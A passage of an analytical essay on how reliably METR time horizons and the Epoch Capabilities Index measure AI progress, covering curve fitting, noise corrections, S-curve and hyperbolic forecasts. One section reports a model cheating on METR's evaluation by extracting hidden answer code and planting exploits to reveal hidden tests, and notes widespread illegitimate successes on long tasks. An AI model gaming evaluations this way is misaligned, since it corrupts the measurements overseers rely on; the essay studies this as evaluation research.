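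METR then tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the curve. Some capped the success rate just below 100%, others used curves with thicker tails, and a few smoothed the data. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it from the rest. A logistic curve with the same β for every model gave the best predictions. METR's figures imply a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6 on that curve. With a shared β, the 50% and 80% horizons have to grow at the same rate, so the gap between 97 and 123 days would disappear.

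The task lengths are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual human completion times are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded, since some of them rank highest only because their lengths were overestimated. If a model succeeds on a task recorded as 24 hours that really takes 10, its estimated horizon will be too high.

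METR estimated the size of this bias with a method called SIMEX, which adds more noise to the data, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates backwards to zero noise. For Opus 4.6 this gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the uncorrected estimate. The extrapolation is very uncertain, because adding noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes raised the horizon by 150%. A cruder check, which treated every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%.

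METR nevertheless thinks the choice of tasks is the biggest source of uncertainty. Only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving those out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but it cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of AI research tasks account for almost all of that drop. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

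The published intervals account for the choice of tasks, which often changes the estimated horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Most of the reasonable alternatives in METR's review fall inside those intervals, but this is only mildly reassuring because the intervals are very wide and most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizon.

### What the errors do to a doubling time

The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes and ends with different estimates for Opus 4.6.

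| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Doubling time | Factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published | 14.5 hours | 90 days | 16.8 |
| After the correction | 11 h 59 min | 97 days | 13.7 |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours | 109 days | 10.2 |
| Adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 118 days | 8.5 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 122 days | 8.0 |
| Private tasks, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 143 days | 5.8 |

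The starting value of 60 minutes comes from METR's January 2026 table, so it predates the correction and includes the public tasks. This probably matters little, because the correction had less effect on earlier models and the noise adjustment hardly changed any horizon before Opus 4.5. If the true starting value were 10% lower or higher, the 97 days would become 93 or 100.

The statistical intervals give a wider range than any of these choices. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's risk report of May 2026 put the best public models at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's starting point is fixed at 60 minutes, that range gives doubling times of 58 to 149 days. Including Claude 3.7 Sonnet's range of 32 to 106 minutes widens this to 57 to 167 days if the two errors are independent. They aren't quite independent, because both models attempted the same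 tasks, and a set that is too easy for one is probably too easy for the other. The true range is therefore somewhat narrower.

Measuring the latest horizon at twice its true value adds exactly one doubling to the series, and measuring it at half removes one. The effect on the doubling time depends on how many doublings the series really had. Here the true doubling time is always 131 days, and the earlier horizons are all correct.

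| Time between the two models | True number of doublings | Doubling time if the latest horizon is twice too high | If it is half its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141 days | 1.1 | 68 days | 1,847 days |
| 346 days | 2.6 | 95 days | 211 days |
| 3 years | 8.4 | 117 days | 149 days |
| 7 years | 19.5 | 125 days | 138 days |

METR's change of testing software is a real example. Before the January update, METR ran five models on the same tasks with both its old and new software. With the new software, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. These models came out 166 days apart, so the doubling time between them is 441 days with the old software and 155 with the new. If we start instead from GPT-4o, which came out 504 days before Sonnet 4.5, the change of software only shortens the doubling time from 135 days to 106. All of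 these horizons are within each other's error ranges, so METR had no reason to consider any of them wrong.

A growth rate fitted to many models is less sensitive to measurement error than one calculated from two. Suppose 11 record-setting models come out at even intervals over three years, and their horizons double exactly every 131 days. Reducing the last four horizons by 20% lengthens the fitted doubling time to 138 days, and reducing them by 40% lengthens it to 148 days. Poleg, who charts METR's published results, gives METR's fitted doubling times for a later file of 26 models as about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. The January figures were 196 and 131 days. The trend changed little despite the correction, but METR had also added new models by then, and their high horizons could have offset the correction's effect.

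### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the question of how to score cheating made more difference than everything in the March review. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

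METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but it also calculated the horizon with those attempts left out and with them counted as successes. The last two columns below show the growth from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon over the 141 days between the models.

| Cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% range | Growth from Opus 4.6 | Growth at the ends of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Slight fall, halving in about 4.6 years | Halving in 112 days to doubling in 81 days |
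| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Doubling in 55 days | Doubling in 3.3 years to doubling in 14 days |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Doubling in 31 days or less | |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why that range goes up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. No task in the set takes a human longer than 30 hours.

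One set of attempts can produce horizons so far apart because the curve's slope is shallow. If β is 0.6, as it was for Opus 4.6, a model with an 11.3-hour horizon succeeds on 45% of 16-hour tasks. That success rate rises to 71% for a 71-hour horizon and 84% for a 270-hour horizon. The horizon therefore becomes 24 times as long while the success rate on the longest tasks less than doubles.

The figures of 11.3 and 270 hours are most naturally read as lower and upper limits on what the model would have scored without cheating. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure gives the lower figure, which is right only if the model couldn't have solved any of those tasks honestly, and counting them all as successes gives the upper one, which is right only if it could have solved every one. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but the growth rate could still be almost anything from zero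 to a doubling every month.

METR judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a sensible basis for a decision about risk, but because METR used the trend to interpret the measurement, the measurement can't also serve as evidence for the trend.

Scoring also determines whether the model is included in the trend, because METR fits its line only to record-setting models. METR's usual scoring gives GPT-5.6 Sol 11.3 hours, which is about level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It would therefore drop out of the fit. At 71 or 270 hours, it would be the highest point. If the last of the 11 models in the earlier example were as far above the trend as 71 hours would be, the fitted doubling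 time would shorten from 131 days to about 121. At 270 hours, it would shorten to about 110. These changes are noticeable but much smaller than the differences between the two-model comparisons in the table.

Other models cheat too. Metavert reports that METR's May risk report found at least 16% of scored successes on tasks over 8 hours to be illegitimate. If a model appears to succeed on 60% of 8-hour tasks, and 16% of those successes are illegitimate, its real success rate is about 50%. With a β of 0.6, this correction lowers the implied horizon from 16 hours to 8. A full refit would also use the other tasks, so the actual effect could be smaller.

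### "At least 16 hours"

METR gave only a lower limit of 16 hours for the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released about two months after Opus 4.6. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. If the two models were released 60 days apart, this lower limit means the horizon doubled every 144 days or faster. The doubling time would be 42 days if Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, and 25 days if it was 64 hours.

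Fitting a trend with exactly 16 hours for Mythos Preview would make growth look too slow if the model's real horizon was much longer. Leaving the model out is no better, because that removes a data point for being high. As more models pass 16 hours, either method would produce an apparent slowdown caused entirely by the limits of the task set.

Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, since the researchers know only that those patients survived at least that long. The standard solution is to use only that lower bound. Fitting a trend to time horizons normally uses the probability of each model's measured horizon under that trend, but for Mythos Preview it would use the probability of any horizon above 16 hours.

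If horizons kept growing from Opus 4.5 at the doubling times METR estimated in January (196, 131 and 89 days), Mythos Preview would have a horizon of roughly 9, 11 or 15 hours. If models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the natural log scale, the probabilities of a horizon above 16 hours are about 3%, 11% and 41%. Mythos Preview's result of more than 16 hours therefore favours the 89-day trend over the 131-day trend by nearly 4 to 1. This is moderate evidence, and the ratio somewhat overstates it because the calculation treats Opus 4.5's horizon as exact. The result also can't distinguish the 89-day trend from a much faster one, because any trend that predicts a horizon far above 16 hours fits it almost perfectly.

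The 80% horizon, which avoids the upper end of the task set, is still measurable, at 3 hours 6 minutes. That is 1.4 doublings from the 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, or one every 43 days. But METR's review found that the choice of curve alone can change an 80% horizon by up to a factor of two, which is one doubling.

### Whether each doubling is the same size

In an October 2026 analysis, Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, although difficulty rises fairly steadily elsewhere. A doubling of the horizon within that range therefore means less progress than a doubling elsewhere, but all the calculations so far treat them as equal.

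METR's curve makes the logarithm of the odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f, which can be flat or steep in different places but never slopes the wrong way:

log-odds of success = ability of the AI − β × f(log of human time).

All 26 AIs have the same f and β, and differ only in ability. METR had tried flexible curves before without much success, probably because it fitted a separate one for each AI. A shared curve uses the results of all 26.

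Their second version borrows from item-response theory, which is used for standardised exams. In that theory, a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Each task has its own difficulty, which f predicts only on average. One 10-minute task can be much harder than another, and tasks from the same family tend to be hard or easy together.

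This version also allows repeated attempts at a task to have similar outcomes. If the attempts were independent, an AI would pass all of them or fail all of them on about 60% of tasks, but in the real data it does so on 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at eight tasks, and METR can't narrow its error ranges much by running the same tasks more often.

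To check whether the extra flexibility helped, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each version to four of the groups, and predicted the results on the fifth. They compared both new versions with the shared-β logistic curve, which had predicted best in METR's own review. Both did better on all 12 combinations of four accuracy measures and three ways of weighting the tasks. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where a straight line has to cut through the flat region. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so this work doesn't resolve the uncertainty about Opus 4.6 or later AIs.

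The flat region does change how to read growth in horizons. Suppose AI ability rises at a constant pace and each doubling of the time a task takes humans normally requires 130 days of progress, but doublings between 2 and 30 minutes are a fifth as hard. The horizon would then double every 130 days up to 2 minutes, every 26 days from 2 to 30 minutes, and every 130 days after that. An analyst would see growth speed up and then slow down, even though ability rose at the same pace throughout.

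METR's published horizons are less affected by this than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI's estimated ability, using the scale that best matched METR's horizons. The two series were almost identical, with one accounting for 99.6% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.996). The ability estimates matched METR's horizons more closely than the newly estimated horizons did. METR's straight line averages over the flat region because it uses each AI's results on all the tasks, not just those near that AI's horizon.

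So METR's plot can be a poor guide to how long a task GPT-4o could do half the time, and still a good guide to how fast ability rose. The easy stretch would be a serious problem for a trend in the re-estimated horizons, but METR's trend follows ability quite closely, which weakens the suggestion that the stretch exaggerated METR's growth rate for 2024. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their fit doesn't use release dates, so it can't have created the trend.

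The close match between METR's horizons and ability is partly luck, because it depends on the flat region being short compared with the whole range of tasks. Nobody knows how difficulty changes with task length beyond 30 hours. If difficulty were flat again between a day and a week of human work, the horizon could jump from a day to a week with hardly any gain in ability. If difficulty rose more steeply with task length, the horizon could stall while ability kept rising at its old pace.

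## Exponential, S-shaped or faster: fitting curves to the same points

Summarising growth with a single doubling time assumes that the growth is exponential. If the growth rate is changing, no single doubling time is correct, even when the horizons are measured perfectly. Analysts have fitted four main shapes to METR's data. In the table, h is the horizon, t is time, and the other letters are fitted parameters.

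| Shape | Formula | Growth rate | On a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | h = A × e^(gt) | g, constant | Straight line |
| Piecewise exponential | As above, with a new g after a breakpoint | Changes once | Straight line with a kink |
| S-curve | h = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | k(1 − h/C), always falling | Bends down towards a ceiling, C |
| Hyperbola | h = A / (T − t)^q | q / (T − t), always rising | Bends up, and is infinite at date T |

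An S-curve is hard to recognise early on. When the horizon is a tenth of the ceiling, its growth rate is still 90% of what it was at the start, a drop well within METR's measurement errors. Yet the horizon can then double only 3.3 more times. The inflection comes at date m, when the horizon reaches half its ceiling and the number of minutes it gains each month starts to fall.

### An S-curve with its inflection in the past

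*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. Kwa and colleagues also tried an S-curve in the original time horizon paper, but found an inflection point far in the future.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason why growth might look exponential for years and then stop. They split a model's capability into two parts, the base model and its training in reasoning, and multiplied them:

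h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. In the paper's preferred version, the base and reasoning terms each follow their own S-curve. The base curve has its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning curve has its on 6 June 2026. In this version, gains from larger models and more data were running out just as reasoning became the main source of growth, and growth will end unless there is another breakthrough.

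They support this with a theorem about several S-curves multiplied together, with inflections at regular intervals. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection, keeps growing quickly until the last, and then levels off. But its growth rate falls throughout, because the growth rate of a product is the sum of its parts' growth rates, and every part is slowing. The fitted model can reproduce the faster growth in METR's horizons after 2024 only because its reasoning term switches on partway through, which the theorem doesn't cover.

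### Minutes or logarithms

Ge and colleagues compared their curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between each curve and METR's horizons. The last column shows the square root of that error, which is a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | What the analysts fitted it to | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
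| Two-part model, S-curves | Results on individual tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, flexible splines | Results on individual tasks | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponentials | Results on individual tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

This table favours the single S-curve, because it is the only curve fitted to minimise the error shown. Its error is a twelfth of the exponential's, but METR fitted the exponential to minimise the error in logarithms.

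The two-part model with exponentials, in the bottom row, becomes an ordinary exponential if γ₂ is zero, so its best possible error in minutes can't be meaningfully worse than METR's 340. It scored 2,875 because Ge and colleagues fitted it to something else. The errors in the table therefore depend on how the analysts fitted each curve as well as how well its shape suits the data.

Fitting a curve to time horizons in minutes, rather than to their logarithms, gives the newest models most of the influence. If a curve misses both GPT-4 (5.4 minutes on METR's original tasks) and GPT-5 (138 minutes) by 20%, the errors are about 1 minute and 28 minutes, and once squared, the second counts about 650 times as much as the first. If a curve missed all 15 models by the same percentage, the four released from April 2025 onwards would contribute over 80% of the squared error in minutes but 27% in logarithms,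 which is their share of the models.

An S-curve fitted this way can be badly wrong about early models with little effect on its total error. For example, a curve could have its inflection at 103 minutes on 6 June 2025, roughly where METR's horizons were on that date, and pass through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes. It would then give GPT-4 a horizon of about 5 seconds, which is too low by a factor of almost 70. Measured in minutes, that adds no more error than misjudging GPT-5's horizon by 4%.

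Logarithms are the better choice for these data because METR's errors are proportional. The 95% range is 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5, so both extend about a factor of two either way. A fit in minutes gives a 10-minute miss the same weight for both models, although it would be a very large error for GPT-4 and a very small one for GPT-5. The typical misses of 5 and 18 minutes are also both tiny compared with GPT-5's range, so the S-curve's closer fit could easily be a fit to noise. Reporting forecasts in minutes might still suit readers who care about how many hours of work AI can take over, since going from two hours to three saves more work than going from two seconds to three, but it doesn't make the newest measurements more precise.

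The choice of scale probably also explains why the two teams put the inflection in such different places. On a log scale, an S-curve starts out straight and can only bend down, whereas METR's points bend up after 2024. The best-fitting S-curve therefore has its ceiling far above the data and is practically an exponential over the range of the points.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison isn't fair because they fitted the curves by minimising different errors, their own models have more parameters, and they tested every curve on the data they fitted it to.

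The same mistake has also made faster-than-exponential growth look like the better fit. In 2025 a LessWrong post fitted a hyperbola to METR's raw horizons and an exponential to their logarithms, and reported that the hyperbola fitted much better, with a total error of 0.21 against 1.29. Another user refitted the exponential to the raw horizons, and its error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The post's author accepted the correction. The other user also tried an S-curve and a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. By eye, both fitted about as well as the exponential, but they gave very different forecasts.

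### The ceiling, and what came after

An S-curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection, so a date for the inflection also implies a maximum. METR measured time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. Interpolating between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, so an inflection on that date implies a ceiling of about 206 minutes.

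Before the paper came out, METR had already published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, 83 minutes above the fitted ceiling. The model was released five days after the last one in the fit. METR's range for it is very wide and includes the ceiling, so the result doesn't rule the ceiling out. But a point that far above the ceiling has a lot of weight in a fit to raw minutes, and including it would have raised the ceiling and moved the inflection later. An inflection that shifts with one new model is weak evidence about whether growth is slowing.

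Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to reconcile with the S-curve. METR (2026) measured its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, 3.5 times the curve's ceiling. The comparison isn't exact, because METR used its newer tasks, which had raised its estimates by 29% for o3 and 55% for GPT-5. But raising the ceiling by 55% as well gives only 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon. Only the lowest estimate in the previous section, which left out the public tasks and adjusted for noisy task lengths, brings Opus 4.6 down to the raised ceiling. Even then, an S-curve never reaches its ceiling, and METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. So this S-curve failed within months. The exponential trends gave 7 to 9 hours for Opus 4.6, which was also too low but much closer.

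The two-part model is harder to reject because its forecast stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026 and levels off only after that. METR's January tasks can't measure horizons above 16 hours, so they are of little use for detecting a plateau above that level in the second half of 2026. The model's forecast level was probably too low, though. An exponential that doubles every 196 days from GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes reaches only about 6.4 hours by July.

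Scott Alexander's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026; a sigmoid is an S-curve) uses the paper as its main example of calling an inflection too early. His other examples, both repeated year after year, are forecasts that solar power installations were about to level off and UN projections that birth rates would fall more slowly. He agrees that every exponential ends eventually, but thinks forecasters who can't model the cause of a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, that means expecting the trend in AI progress to last another seven years, with a 22% chance of it ending within two.

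If a trend has lasted *a* years, the chance that it ends within the next *b* years is *b* / (*a* + *b*), so the 22% is 2 / (7 + 2). But Alexander counts *a* from the last time the trend changed shape, and by most accounts METR's trend changed in 2024. With *a* set to 2, the chance of another change within two years is 50%. The rule therefore gives much weaker support for the recent doubling time continuing than for AI progress continuing in general. His examples are all cases where forecasters predicted the end of a trend too early, so they can't show how often such predictions turn out right. He does mention one trend that flattened, the airspeed record, which stalled at about 3,500 km/h after several generations of engine.

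Ge and colleagues say their aim was to "highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. The failure of their S-curve doesn't refute their argument that these forecasts are fragile, since they never offered the curve as a rigorous forecast. The title of the conference version, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is a much stronger claim, and the evidence doesn't support it. In that version, they also call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

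### Testing curves on later data

A curve with more parameters can nearly always get closer to the points it was fitted to. A better test is to fit it to the early points and see how well it predicts the later ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks
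- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which a model has five attempts to submit working code, without external tools

For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves. The slowest was a single straight line. Another fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third changed slope once, at the point that best fit the data. Four more bent gradually upwards (a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential), and the last was a hyperbola. METR's horizons were already in logarithms, so for that measure a straight line means exponential growth and an exponential means double exponential growth.

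For METR's horizons, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured its errors on later models. It then added the next observation to the fit, tested again, and repeated this until the data ran out. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months, which is long enough to count as forecasting but short enough to leave data for many tests. It also checked whether leaving out one model, or one block of days, would change which curve performed best.

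Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a straight line from 2023. The best overall fit for those three used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. But several of the upward-bending curves fit individual measures almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

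WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained models for such restricted conditions. A change may also be hard to detect, since the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies can easily train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up.

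This is a much better comparison than the table of squared errors, because every curve had the same data, scale and test. It still relies on some hindsight, because Epoch AI chose in 2026 to separate reasoning from non-reasoning models, when reasoning models were already known to have been a turning point. A forecaster in early 2024 couldn't have made that split. None of the eight curves is an S-curve, so the study can show that progress sped up but not how soon it might level off.

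### Faster releases, same progress

Part of an apparent acceleration can come from companies releasing models more often. Suppose the horizon of the best model a company could release doubles steadily every six months. In the first year the company releases one model, in January, so its latest release is on average six months behind the best model it could release. In the second year it releases a model every two months, which cuts the average delay to one month.

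A daily record of the best available model then rises by 17 months' worth of progress between the two yearly averages, 12 from the passing year and 5 from the shorter delay. The apparent doubling time is 4.2 months, although the real one is still 6. The gain happens only once, because the delay can't fall below zero, but in a short series it looks just like a faster trend.

Frequent releases also affect trends fitted to record-setting models, because each release is another chance for a lucky measurement to set a record. Periods with more releases contribute more points, so they influence the fit more.

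Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways to check for such problems. The first used only models that set a record on release, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third carried the best score forward each day until a better model came out, like the daily record in the example. The fourth drew a straight line between successive records, which removes the jump caused by a shorter delay. Epoch AI's main conclusions held in all four versions, so more frequent releases probably don't account for the acceleration.

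### What the shape costs a forecast

The choice of curve hardly affects a forecast for the next few months, but it can be the most important factor in forecasting a milestone several years away. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The model has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. METR points out that this parameter alone can move the date from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to estimate it from.

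The table shows why, using a simplified calculation. It starts from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and assumes the first doubling takes 131 days. It then shows when horizons would reach three milestones, counting a year of work as 2,000 hours.

| Each doubling takes | A month of work (167 hours) | A year of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | April 2027 | January 2028 | November 2028 |
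| The same time | June 2027 | September 2028 | March 2031 |
| 10% more time than the last | August 2027 | October 2029 | August 2036 |

The dates for a month of work, just under four doublings away, differ by less than five months. The dates for 125 years of work, about 14 doublings away, differ by almost eight years. In the top row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 131 / 0.1 = 1,310 days, so the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029, whereas in the bottom row it always stays finite.

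The date at which a fitted hyperbola becomes infinite depends heavily on the latest measurement. With q equal to 1, a hyperbola through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes and Opus 4.6's 12 hours becomes infinite in early March 2026, about a month after Opus 4.6 came out. If public tasks are excluded, Opus 4.6's result falls to 7 hours 11 minutes and the date moves to early April. With q equal to 2, the corresponding dates are late June and late August. A fit to more than two models would vary less, but these dates show how little the data constrain the curve near its end.

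The main argument for growth faster than exponential comes from the definition of a time horizon. An AI that outperforms humans on tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so if such systems ever exist, the trend must reach infinity at some point. The AI Futures Project finds this convincing enough to prefer a curve that bends upwards. It also expects AI to speed up AI research, which would bend the trend up further, while limits on chips, energy, investment and recruitment could bend it down. The argument from the definition is sound, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins, because the trend could stay exponential for another ten doublings and still reach infinity later.

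The existing data can't show which curve is right. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed METR's task results with four shapes for the growth of ability, and all four fitted equally well. The 95% range for reaching a horizon of 125 years was June 2031 to October 2033 with linear growth in ability, and July 2028 to March 2032 with quadratic growth. Each range assumes its shape is right, so neither includes uncertainty about the choice of shape. A commenter objected that the horizons of models from 2019 onwards would be evidence against some of the shapes, and the post later added an appendix covering all of METR's models.

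METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids the problem by forecasting the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, rather than extrapolating horizons. This share follows an S-curve, but it can't exceed 100%, so nobody has to estimate the ceiling. The curve rises with effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. The model starts with 25–50% of tasks automated in January 2026, and its median forecast for reaching 99% is 2032.

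That forecast moves less when its parameters change. The two that matter most are how quickly further software improvements become harder to find and how much additional effective compute it takes to automate the next tasks. Both would have to be unfavourable to delay 99% automation beyond 2036. Some of this stability arises because METR left out faster-than-exponential growth to keep the model conservative. The parameter values are mostly educated guesses, and the model's author doesn't put much weight on the exact dates.

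## The Epoch Capabilities Index: growth in points, not doublings

The Epoch Capabilities Index is measured in points, unlike time horizons, which are measured in minutes and hours. Epoch AI chose both the size of a point and the position of zero, so a percentage rise or a doubling time on the index has no meaning. Growth in one period can still be compared with growth in another, so the index is mainly useful for checking whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that the pace nearly doubled in April 2024, and METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic's models since October 2025 is also a ratio of growth rates.

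### Joining the benchmarks

A benchmark can only be used to compare models that get some of its questions right and others wrong. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice papers for an American maths contest. GPT-5 scored 91% on the contest papers and 27% on FrontierMath, which is much harder. Both models have scores on the contest papers, so those scores link GSM8K to FrontierMath.

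The method for making such links comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if the questions are about equally hard, because a small increase in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

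Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They adjusted every ability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't force abilities to rise steadily over time.

The formula also means that each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by a constant factor that depends on the benchmark. On an invented benchmark with a slope of 0.2 per point, a gain of 10 points raises a score from 50% to 88%, and another 10 points raise it to 98%. If the index rises in a straight line over time, the odds of a right answer therefore grow exponentially.

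### Why "11% higher" means nothing

The formula depends only on α(C − D), so the predictions stay the same if every ability and difficulty goes up by 100, or if they all double and every slope halves. The zero and unit of the scale therefore have to be chosen. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

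The table expresses the same results on both scales, and on an invented one that puts the two models at 0 and 100.

| | Epoch AI's scale | Ho and colleagues' scale | Invented scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 1.81 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 2.65 | 100 |
| Grok 3 | 138.7 | 2.18 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 2.82 | 120.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro is higher by | 11% | 29% | 175% |
| Growth a year before April 2024 | 8.3 | 0.35 | 41.7 |
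| Growth a year after April 2024 | 15.5 | 0.65 | 77.3 |
| Ratio of the growth rates | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.85 |

Temperature works the same way. A room that warms by 4 degrees an hour is heating twice as fast as one that warms by 2, whether the degrees are Celsius or Fahrenheit, but a day at 20°C isn't twice as warm as one at 10°C.

Ho and colleagues suggest measuring growth against a familiar difference, such as the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, for readers who don't know how much a point represents. That jump is 24 points, so growth of 15.5 points a year is about two-thirds of that jump each year.

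### The break in April 2024

To find when the pace changed, Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record. It then fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint. The date with the smallest squared errors was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it. Epoch AI calls this a 90% acceleration, although a ratio of 1.85 is an increase of 85%.

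Epoch AI compared this fit with a single line using two standard measures, AIC and BIC, that penalise extra parameters. Two lines scored better on both, with evidence ratios of 13.5 and 5.7 to 1. These ratios probably overstate the case for two lines somewhat, because both measures count the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, while searching 5,000 dates for it gives more chances to fit an accidental kink than an ordinary parameter would.

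Epoch AI also resampled the models and refitted the lines each time:

| | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The estimate of the earlier growth rate is weak because only six of the 17 records come before the break. Four of those six fall within 14 weeks, between December 2021 and March 2022, and they run from 104 to 119 on the index. That rise reflects the start of the dataset rather than a burst of progress, because the first model in any dataset sets a record just by being first, and the next few can easily beat it.

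The early scores are also uncertain. GPT-4's score is 125.8, with a range of 114.6 to 132.7, a width equal to about two years of growth at the earlier pace. Gemini 3 Pro's range is narrower, at 151.5 to 158.4. A likely reason for GPT-4's wide range is that some of its benchmark results, like the 92% and 1% above, are near the top or bottom of the scale, where a large change in ability hardly changes the result.

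Refitting the two lines to Epoch AI's published scores shows how much this matters. Here the break stays at 8 April 2024.

| Records used | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17, as published | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
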